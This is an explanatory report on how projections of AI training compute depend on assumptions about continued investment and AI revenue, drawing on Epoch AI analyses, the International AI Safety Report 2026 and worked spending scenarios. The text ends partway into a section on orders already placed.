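# Continued investment and AI revenue as assumptions behind projections of AI compute

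## What is a compute projection, and where does money enter it?

A compute projection estimates how much computing power, or compute, AI developers will use to train or run AI systems at some future date. Researchers measure compute in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

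Compute capacity is the stock of AI chips in place and usable at a given time. It lags behind sales because a chip counts only once it has reached a data centre and started work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s (the chip used as a common unit), of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

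Building up this stock takes capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, lead this spending. Among them are Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The developers of the best-known models often own few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

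### Why risk assessors project compute

Nobody can extrapolate a dangerous capability directly, but compute has a long record, and capability has tended to follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for policymakers published in February 2026, lists compute, algorithms and data as the inputs that drive progress at the frontier (the most capable models of the day). Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study from September 2025, reports that a straight-line extrapolation of compute made in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

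*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much AI progress would be delayed if compute grew more slowly. It measures progress by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes 50% of the time. Between 2019 and 2025, both the time horizon and research compute grew at steady exponential rates. The paper adds the assumption that better algorithms come mainly from experiments, which themselves use compute, and derives that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, agents that can complete a month-long task 50% of the time arrive in 2033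 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. They assume in their model that AI researchers cannot speed up algorithmic progress without more chips. When they tested the model on two families of open models, the results were broadly consistent with it but gave only limited support. If the model is right, though, a change in spending plans can shift the arrival of an AI capability by years.

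Governance research also relies on projected compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified pause in frontier development between two rival powers. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other side has to respond. In the worked example, voluntary cooperation can be sustained through month 18.9. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months; with slower growth, the response window would shrink more slowly. Other researchers need projections to estimate how many models will cross a regulatory threshold in FLOP. Epoch AI's counts of such models use investment in the largest training run as one of three explicit inputs.

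### The growth identity

Behind every projection of training compute stands the same arithmetic. A training run uses some number of chips, working at some fraction of their top speed, for some length of time. How many chips there are, and how fast, depends on how much buyers have spent and on how much computing each dollar bought. Growth factors multiply, so:

**growth in training compute = growth in spending on hardware × growth in price-performance × change in training length × change in utilisation × change in the share of chips given to one run**

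Price-performance is the amount of computing a dollar of hardware buys. Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. The spending term is, strictly, the total spent on chips still in use. This total grows at the same rate as annual spending while annual spending grows steadily, but their growth rates differ once annual spending levels off.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times.

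Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has improved by 49% a year since 2023, with an interval of 36% to 66%. It measures price-performance by dividing the combined peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The improvement has been uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. Gains in chip speed alone overstate the saving, because faster chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100, at about 5.5 times the price.

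Training runs have also become longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The evidence on utilisation is thin. Only 22 models in Epoch AI's data have an estimate, and these suggest that utilisation has grown by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with an uncertainty interval that includes no growth.

The remaining factors are spending and the share of chips that goes to one run. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Dividing 2.5 by the 1.49-fold annual growth in price-performance gives growth in chip spending of about 1.7 times a year, which agrees with the roughly 70% annual growth in hyperscalers' capex. No one publishes a series for the share of chips that goes to one run, so its growth has to be inferred by dividing the fivefold growth by the other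 factors, which leaves about 1.3 times a year.

| Factor | Growth per year | Part of the fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware, whole industry | 1.7× | 32% |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 25% |
| Training length | 1.4× | 21% |
| Share of chips given to one run (remainder) | 1.3× | 16% |
| Utilisation | 1.1× | 6% |

The last column compares logarithms because the growth factors multiply. The table shows only rough magnitudes, since the rates cover different periods and the uncertainty in the fivefold figure alone could put the remainder anywhere from roughly 1.0 to 1.6. The remainder has some independent support. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, which would have increased OpenAI's share by about a third.

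Rising spending accounts for about a third of the growth in compute for the industry as a whole. It accounts for more of a single developer's growth, because the developer also has to pay for its rising share of the world's chips. Together, these two factors have made the hardware behind the largest runs about 2.2 times more expensive each year, which is close to half of the growth. (Epoch AI's 2025 study, which directly counted the cost of equipping the largest clusters, gives a somewhat lower 1.9.) The cost of a training run has risen faster still, because runs also occupy their chips for longer. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated the amortised cost of a run, which includes energy and a share of the chips' price based on how much of their working life the run uses. It found that this cost has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Epoch AI's current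 figure for training costs is 3.5 times a year. Multiplying that by the gain in price-performance gives 5.2, so rising cost and cheaper computing together account for essentially the whole trend, and rising cost for more than three quarters of it.

Two of the factors other than industry spending have ceilings: the length of a run and its share of the world's chips. A rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake a very long run. Epoch AI puts the sensible limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, though its 2025 study cites reports that run lengths had already settled at about two months. A run's share of the world's chips is the developer's share of those chips multiplied by the run's share of the developer's chips. The run's share may fall, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes developers putting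 a great deal of compute into experiments that test training recipes before any large run begins. Epoch AI illustrates the limit on the developer's share with an example. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples, they hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow no faster than the industry's.

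Once both ceilings are reached, spending must grow faster to keep compute growing at the same rate. If price-performance and utilisation keep improving as they do now, fivefold annual growth in compute would require industry spending to triple every year, whereas it now grows 1.7-fold. Epoch AI notes that even fourfold growth would require capex to more than double annually, and it sees no guarantee that capex will keep growing rapidly after 2026. Longer projections therefore depend more on assumptions about spending.

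### Trend, feasibility and forecast

People discussing future compute often use the same number to make different claims. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is an observed trend. It describes training runs that companies have already paid for, so it would remain true even if they all stopped buying chips tomorrow.

A feasibility analysis estimates whether growth in training compute could physically continue. In August 2024, Epoch AI published one that put the growth trend at fourfold a year. It estimated the largest training run that each of four possible constraints would allow in 2030: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and the unavoidable delays inside a training computation. Power was the tightest constraint, with a network of data centres across the United States able to support a run of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰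 FLOP. Chip production would allow 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and the limits from data and delays were mostly higher. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. Whether developers would attempt them depended on their willingness to invest, and a thorough study of that question was outside the analysis's scope.

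In 2025, Epoch AI argued in *AI in 2030* that training compute would probably keep growing four- to fivefold a year for the rest of the decade, which would bring the largest models to about 10²⁹ FLOP. That is close to the figure judged feasible in 2024, but predicting that it will be reached is a much stronger claim than saying it could be. The forecast can fail even if there are enough power stations, chip factories and data, because nobody places the orders. Epoch AI names continued investment as the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

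The investment assumption is that spending on AI computing will keep growing at the rate a projection needs. Forecasters make this assumption when they extend the observed trend, even if they never mention money, because rising budgets are part of the past growth rate, as the identity shows. A feasibility analysis does not support the assumption, because it can show that enough chips and electricity would be available to a buyer but takes for granted that someone will pay for them.

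A projection can avoid the commitment by stating its condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, calculates that if the fivefold trend were to continue until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times today's compute. The arithmetic in this conditional projection holds whatever investors do, but using it to forecast 2030 requires judging how likely the trend is to continue.

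### What the spending depends on

Judging the condition requires knowing where the money for chips comes from. More compute requires more spending, and a company can spend only the cash it has or can raise from lenders and shareholders. The hyperscalers long covered this spending with cash from their existing businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that the combined capex of the five companies named above was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Once it does, further growth in spending depends on savings or outside finance.

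Lenders and shareholders expect the money back, so the finance depends on revenue from AI or on a belief that revenue will come. Epoch AI points out that investment can come well ahead of the returns investors expect, so low revenue today does not by itself stop the growth of compute. Investors' belief in future revenue can sustain that growth for some years, but it is harder to extrapolate than sales figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that if the investments fail to produce revenue, companies may cut them sharply, and the fivefold annual growth in training compute "would slow substantially".

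Compute growth also affects investment. Investors keep spending partly because each larger model has been more capable and easier to sell than the last, so a slowdown in compute growth could weaken the case for the spending needed to reverse it. Lower investment would reduce compute growth only after a delay. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity that opens in 2027 and 2028 will reflect what investors believed in 2025 and 2026.

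## Do published projections and assessments state the assumption?

Researchers who project AI compute have known since at least 2018 that a shortage of money could end its growth. A projection can test the investment assumption by weighing evidence on whether anyone will pay for the compute, state it as a condition without judging it, or leave it out. Some of the best-known documents treat the assumption differently from one chapter to another.

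### Early warnings about cost

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", drew wide attention to the growth of training compute. Between the image classifier AlexNet (2012) and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero (2017), the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI attributed most of this growth to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so absolute limits seemed far away. OpenAI expected cost to stop the trend eventually, but thought it could last several more years "if sufficient economic incentive exists". OpenAI therefore stated the investment assumption openly, but did not examine how strong the incentive was.

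Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how long anyone could afford it. Computing became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The time remaining then follows from a guess at the most anyone would spend:

**years left = years for the cost to rise tenfold × log₁₀(spending ceiling ÷ current cost)**

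Carey put the current cost at $10 million. For a private company he set the ceiling at $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year, which left 3.5 to 4.5 years before the cost reached it. For the US government he set it at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's share at its peak, which left five to six years. Because the time left grows with the logarithm of the ceiling, raising the ceiling tenfold adds little more than a year.

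Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) treated the limit on spending as a separate parameter, called willingness to spend. She set the most that anyone would pay for a single training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, based on earlier national projects. In her spreadsheet, the most expensive run costs $1 billion in 2025, spending doubles every two years after that, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. Compute for the largest run therefore grows about 1.9-fold a year, far slower than in recent years. The forecast included this slowdown because Cotra projected spending separately instead of extending the compute trend.

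In *AI and Compute*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated the cost of continuing OpenAI's compute trend. At Google's cloud prices, a model on the trend line would have cost about $450 million at the end of 2021. It would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by the middle of 2026. Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only a little later, by May 2027. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest. They advised governments to invest in researchers and better algorithms instead of simply trying to outspend rivals on compute.

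The 3.4-month doubling had ended before CSET's warning. According to a forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend predicted about ten doublings. GPT-3, released in 2020, used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend line predicted for its release date, by Lohn and Musser's own figures. Epoch AI later estimated that compute had doubled every six months, or quadrupled every year, since deep learning began. If the trend line that Lohn and Musser priced had continued to the middle of 2025, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times the estimate for Grok 4.

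The slower trend, a fourfold annual rise, has lasted longer than the cost arguments suggested. Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as physicists had spent on finding the Higgs boson. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion, which approaches the Higgs figure. In Epoch AI's central scenario for 2030, one company's training cluster costs $200 billion, the sum that Carey took as the limit for the US government. A cluster serves many runs, so any one run would cost less. The early critics showed that a tenfold annual rise had to stop soon, but they could say much less about a fourfold rise, because a slower trend takes longer to reach any ceiling and the ceilings were guesses.

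### Feasibility studies and the question of who pays

By 2024, projections were including cost limits. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) projected that effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms, could reach about a million times the amount used for GPT-4 within expected cost and hardware constraints. It explicitly assumed that all the money would come from private companies on the scale of today's large technology firms, and it stated roughly how much they could afford.

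Epoch AI's August 2024 feasibility analysis covered the physical limits in far more detail. The table lists each limit on the largest training run with the projected supply it is based on.

| Constraint | Projected for 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, network across the US | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
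| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays inside the computation) | 290 to 440 microseconds per layer of the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate, for example, compares what a training run would need with what one company could supply. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. US data centre capacity could grow from about 40 to 90 gigawatts, with about 30 left for AI after other uses. If the largest company held a third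 of that and gave 80% of its share to one run, the run would have 8 gigawatts, about 2 more than it needs.

The supply estimates also depend on investment, although none of these steps tests whether a buyer exists. Utilities and chipmakers expand because they expect orders, and Epoch AI used their expansion plans as inputs. Its model also assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production, reasoning that large investments in chips would bring large investments in power. Epoch AI warned that chip capacity might fall short if capital expenditure did not accelerate substantially. The feasible range therefore depends on a developer paying for the cluster and on suppliers building years earlier in the hope that it will. More money could also loosen the limits. A buyer willing to fund new power stations could get far more electricity with three to five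 years' notice, and Epoch AI put the cost of powering the chips at only about 40% of the cost of the chips.

Epoch AI gave reasons to think that someone might pay for the cluster, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not conclude that anyone would. Spending on training runs had been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a data centre for 2028 that could cost $100 billion. Epoch AI also named evidence that might convince investors, such as a model like GPT-5 bringing in more than $20 billion in its first year, or AI systems that could work independently in the background. Its largest argument was that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so an AI that could replace much of their labour would justify trillions of dollars of investment.

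The wage argument gives the potential payoff but not its probability or timing, and investors need estimates of both to decide how much to spend before 2030. Epoch AI concluded only that investment on this scale was "at least plausible".

### Investment as a trend of its own

A year later, Epoch AI addressed the question it had set aside. *AI in 2030* has a chapter on investment, as well as chapters on compute, data, hardware and energy. Google DeepMind, whose parent company Alphabet is one of the hyperscalers, commissioned the study, but the conclusions are Epoch AI's own. Epoch AI lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons compute might depart from its trend. It also lists tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how developers build AI, for example if AI takes over much of the research.

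The chapter reports that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and the price of the hardware in the largest clusters 1.9-fold a year. If this growth continues, the largest cluster of 2030 will cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP in 2025. Epoch AI considered the clusters planned up to 2028 already "priced in", because chipmakers' and developers' spending plans matched the trend. For later years, the argument that the trend will continue depends on AI revenue.

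Revenue at the largest AI developers had been growing two- to threefold a year, and Epoch AI projected that it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, about as much as the clusters would cost. Investors could then use sales from each generation of models to decide whether to fund the next. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's share price also reflected an expectation of large AI revenue. At the company's profit margins of the time, the price was justified only if its annual revenue grew to about $200 billion and its customers sold even more than that in AI services. Epoch AI also estimated that GDP might rise by 7% to 10% if AI doubled workers' output on half of all tasks that people can do remotely.

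This tests the investment assumption, but only loosely. Annual growth of two- to threefold is a wide range over five years, turning each $1 billion of revenue in 2025 into $32 billion by 2030 at the lower rate and $243 billion at the higher. Comparing total sales with the price of one cluster leaves out what developers spend on staff, other chips and serving customers. The argument is also partly circular, since Epoch AI expects models to improve because compute will grow, and expects investors to keep funding compute because models will improve.

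Epoch AI also describes how investment could fall. If capabilities stalled, investors might no longer expect large training runs to pay off, and companies might concentrate on selling cheap access to models similar to existing ones. A war, a recession or new regulation could also cut investment. Epoch AI also allows that investment could be higher than expected. In a simplified economic model where one sufficiently large training run can automate all work, the best level of investment soon exceeds a tenth of world GDP.

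The chapter gives no figure for spending in the pessimistic case, but Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published four months earlier, does. It projects how many models will cross a given threshold under three investment scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
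| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction, AI progress disappoints, and spending on the largest cluster then stays flat. In the aggressive scenario, investors are convinced that widespread automation is imminent, and spending grows until power and available capital limit it. The number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP still rises quickly in the conservative scenario, so a regulator using that threshold would face dozens of models even if investment levelled off. These totals don't show how much of the difference between 61 and 235 comes from investment, because the scenarios also differ in how many models developers publish and how many come close to the largest run.

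Epoch AI bases its median figure of $200 billion on the same reasoning as *AI in 2030*. Spending and revenue have been rising at a similar pace, so it expects both trends to continue. It checked the figure against forecasts by 13 of its staff, which were roughly in line. It also lowered the investment figures for the median and aggressive scenarios because they implied an unreasonably high total power demand for 2030. The median projection therefore accounts for a physical limit on spending, but it includes no comparable check on whether investors would provide the money.

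Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, state the condition more strictly. They ask whether developers with small, fixed budgets will eventually match the companies that spend ever more. In their model, better hardware multiplies everyone's compute by g_h each year and better algorithms and data by g_a, while growing investment multiplies only the frontier developer's, by g_i. If both start from the same effective compute C₀, then after t years:

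**frontier developer: (g_i × g_a × g_h)ᵗ × C₀  fixed-budget developer: (g_a × g_h)ᵗ × C₀**

The ratio of the frontier developer's compute to the other developer's is g_iᵗ, so the frontier developer's lead comes entirely from rising investment. If rising investment doubles the frontier developer's compute every year, that developer has 32 times as much as the other after five years. If spending levels off, g_i falls to 1 and the ratio stops growing.

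Fogelson and colleagues write that exponential growth in frontier compute can persist only if revenue grows fast enough with scale to justify the expense. They say revenue has done so thus far, citing one analysis from 2025, and call for more research on how revenue rises with compute. Epoch AI's condition is weaker because it allows investors to spend long before they see returns, so growth could meet it for several years without meeting the condition set by Fogelson and colleagues.

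*Two AI Metrics Diverged* also addresses whether the spending can earn a return. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions a model answers correctly, the advantage from exponentially higher spending eventually shrinks to zero. On some measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the advantage lasts. Cheaper rivals would therefore catch up with a developer selling near-perfect performance on routine tasks, while a developer paid for ever longer tasks could keep its lead. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that the commercial case for further exponential growth depends on which kind of performance customers will pay for.

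### What policymakers read

The *International AI Safety Report* passes such projections on to governments. Bengio and colleagues treat investment differently in different parts of the 2026 edition.

The executive summary by Bengio and colleagues cites the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers have announced for data centres as a sign of confidence. Its examples of why progress might slow before 2030 are bottlenecks in data and energy. The summary box at the start of section 1.3, on capabilities by 2030, opens with the expectation that investment will grow significantly, and says that technical limits or energy shortages could hold back progress "despite large investments". Capital appears as a possible constraint only in the box's last point, which is about the years after 2030. Someone who read only these summaries would more or less take continued investment before 2030 for granted.

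In the main text, Bengio and colleagues call exponential growth in compute, algorithms and data "technically feasible until around 2030". They cite Epoch AI's 2024 study and trends page as analyses of constraints "such as production capabilities, investment, and technological progress". The 2024 study included investment in its supply projections, as part of the planned expansion of factories and power stations, but left developers' willingness to pay outside its scope. The quoted wording could still suggest that someone had tested whether the investment would come.

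Bengio and colleagues' warning about sharp cuts in investment appears a few pages later, under the heading of diminishing economic returns. They say revenue might fall short because consumers' trust in AI is low on average and many businesses are struggling to adopt it, so the returns on the spending are uncertain. They expect progress to depend more on better algorithms if those returns don't materialize.

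The Report states the investment assumption most explicitly in the technical supplement at the end of the section. There, Bengio and colleagues write that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030, "if investment is sustained". They add that nobody knows whether it will be, and call this a major reason for uncertainty about future capabilities. Their list of evidence gaps also includes whether capital expenditure can keep pace with the demands of AI development. Busy policymakers are least likely to read these parts of the Report.

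### Two growth figures for 2030

Section 1.3 also gives two figures for how much training compute could grow. According to the summary box, it could grow 125-fold by 2030 "without hitting hard limits in energy, chips ...". In the main text, Bengio and colleagues write that it would grow roughly 3,000-fold if the fivefold annual trend continued.

Both figures fit fivefold annual growth, which gives 5³ = 125 over three years and 5⁵ = 3,125 over five. The larger figure matches the five years from 2025, the year of the latest data in the Report, to 2030. Bengio and colleagues give neither a source nor a starting year for the 125-fold figure, so the three-year period is an inference from the arithmetic. For the larger figure, they cite Epoch AI's trends page and a 2024 analysis that put growth at four- to fivefold a year. Fourfold annual growth would give only 4⁵, or about 1,000, over five years,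 the multiple Epoch AI uses in *AI in 2030*.

The technical supplement gives a third figure, a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The three figures can be compared by converting each into the size of a training run, using Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as "today" in the first two.

| Where it appears | Increase by 2030 | Starting from | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
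|---|---|---|---|
| Summary box | 125-fold | Grok 4 (assumed) | 6 × 10²⁸ |
| Technical supplement | 10,000-fold | GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Main text | about 3,000-fold | Grok 4 (assumed) | 1.5 × 10³⁰ |

The smallest and largest results differ by a factor of 24. The middle one is the same size as the training run that Epoch AI judged likely to be feasible. The largest is more than seven times that size and close to the most that Epoch AI thought a power network across the United States could support. A reader who combined the 3,000-fold increase with the assurance about hard limits would overstate what the feasibility study showed. A smaller starting point would proportionally reduce every result based on "today".

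The choice of figure also changes how much investment the projection requires. Once run length and chip share reach their limits, industry spending would have to triple every year, so two more years would multiply annual spending by nine.

### Investment in the OECD scenarios

Bengio and colleagues include four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to show how widely the future could vary. In the first, AI progress stalls and systems remain about as capable as in 2025. In the second, progress slows. In the third, it continues at its recent pace, and in the fourth, it accelerates until AI matches or exceeds people at cognitive work.

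Investment is a factor in the first two scenarios. In the first, a significant drop in AI investment is one of four possible causes of the stall, along with diminishing returns from larger training runs, limited access to computing resources and a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs. In the second, slower progress lowers investors' returns, and the resulting fall in investment makes it harder to keep scaling, which slows progress further.

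The descriptions of the two faster scenarios do not mention investors. In the scenario where progress continues, compute and data keep growing without reaching substantial limits before 2030. In the one where progress accelerates, developers keep scaling at the present rate or faster, helped by algorithmic breakthroughs and AI coding assistants. These two scenarios need the most money, so they depend most on the investment assumption that their descriptions leave out. A reader comparing all four scenarios could conclude that investment matters only when it falls short.

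The OECD compares its stall scenario to the speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 because of practical limits, and its slowdown scenario to antibiotic discovery, where researchers had already found the easiest drugs. It describes neither as a case of investors withdrawing from a technology that was still improving. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and report little agreement among experts on which is most likely. They attach no probability to a drop in investment and do not say how large a drop would move the world from the third scenario to the second.

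## How much would compute growth slow if spending stopped rising?

Training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range Epoch AI used in 2025, rises about 410-fold in four years. If spending stayed level and all the growth came from better chips, at 1.4-fold a year, it would rise about fourfold. With Epoch AI's latest figures of fivefold and 1.49-fold a year, the increases are 625-fold and about fivefold. This comparison exaggerates the effect of level spending. It leaves out growth from training runs that last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips, neither of which requires a bigger industry budget. It also assumes that the stock of chips grows no faster than each year's purchases.

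### Three spending paths

A worked example can separate these effects. Suppose that spending on AI chips takes one of three paths from the same starting year. It keeps growing 1.7-fold a year, it stays flat, or it halves at once and stays there. On every path price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, and each chip works for five years and then retires. Before the starting year, purchases of compute had been growing about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). Then:

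**compute bought in year n = spending in year n × 1.49ⁿ**

**compute capacity = compute bought in the latest five years**

| After four years (start = 1) | Spending grows | Spending stays flat | Spending halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual spending | 8.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compute bought in the year | 41 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Compute capacity | 41 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Largest training run | 165 | 32 | 17 |

If spending stayed flat, compute purchases would grow about fivefold over four years instead of 41-fold. The difference is a factor of 8.4 however fast chips improve, because the 41-fold figure assumes that spending grows 1.7-fold a year (1.7⁴ ≈ 8.4). Given the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of price-performance, growth with flat spending ranges from 3.4-fold to 7.6-fold.

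Growth in capacity slows more gently than growth in purchases. If spending stays flat, capacity grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, approaching the 1.49-fold that better chips alone provide. Even if spending halves, capacity grows 44% in the first year, because the chips retiring then were bought when the industry purchased about a fortieth as much computing. Capacity shrinks only if purchases fall below retirements. For that to happen in the first year, spending would have to fall by more than 98%. In the fifth year, when the starting year's large purchases retire, it would have to be about 86% below its starting level.

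The example holds price-performance steady, but a real slump might change it. Most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose margins are high. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 × 10¹², counting only what Google pays its manufacturers. If weak demand forced Nvidia to cut prices, each remaining dollar would buy more. But a long slump could also delay new generations of chips, which have supplied most of the recent gains in price-performance.

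The largest training run can keep growing for longer than capacity does. The last row of the table assumes that increases in run length, utilisation and the run's share of chips will together double a run's compute each year for two more years, as they have recently, and then stop. A developer could raise the run's share faster than that. Whitfill and colleagues take training compute to be a tenth of what a developer spends on research and development, so devoting all of that spending to training would raise training compute tenfold, but only once. On the flat path, staying on the fivefold trend would require the run's share to rise about eightfold over two years and 24-fold over three. The developer could therefore stay on trend for two years but not three, and by the end of the second year it would have given up most of the experiments that improve its algorithms.

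A developer can also keep growing by taking a larger share of the industry's chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year. If industry spending stayed flat, they would have virtually all of the world's compute within two years, compared with 80% within five years if spending kept rising. The newest models may therefore keep growing as fast as before for a year or two after spending levels off.

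### Lead times can slow growth without a loss of confidence

Investors may fund AI more slowly even if they still believe in it. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that longer lead times between planning a project and deploying the resulting model will slow compute growth.

Epoch AI expects investors to scale up compute about tenfold at a time, though they could in principle pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They would release products at each step and check the returns before paying for the next. GATE, an economic model of AI automation, implies that investing $25 trillion today would be optimal, but Epoch AI calls that prediction dubious. Returns are deeply uncertain, and when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

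Each step takes longer than the one before, because a larger order requires more construction.

| What the developer has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
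| Upgrade a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

As spending rises from $30 million to $300 billion, the lead time grows by four to five years, or about one year for each tenfold increase. If investors raise spending tenfold and then wait w years for results before raising it again, growth averages a factor of 10^(1/w) a year. A two-year wait allows 3.2-fold annual growth, a three-year wait 2.2-fold, and a five-year wait 1.6-fold. Growth therefore slows as waits lengthen, even if investors remain confident. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. Extending that trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times delay it to about 2035.

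The size of the effect is uncertain. The essay estimates the extra delay per tenfold increase at about a year in one passage and eight months in another, and gives four months as a possibility. Companies can also build faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI suggests that companies could seek permits before they have the money, or a government could pay to speed up construction.

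The record since then gives the argument mixed support. Very large sites take years to build, but Epoch AI's current estimate of about two years is near the bottom of the essay's range, and Meta's Hyperion site, which the essay projected for late 2029 or 2030, should hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Spending has also sped up. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Investors have so far committed to each step before seeing the full results of the last one. The lead-time argument depends on investors becoming more cautious as the sums grow. That is plausible at $300 billion a step, but it has not happened yet.

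### Orders already placed

The same delay keeps capacity rising after confidence falls, until companies have received the chips and buildings they already ordered.

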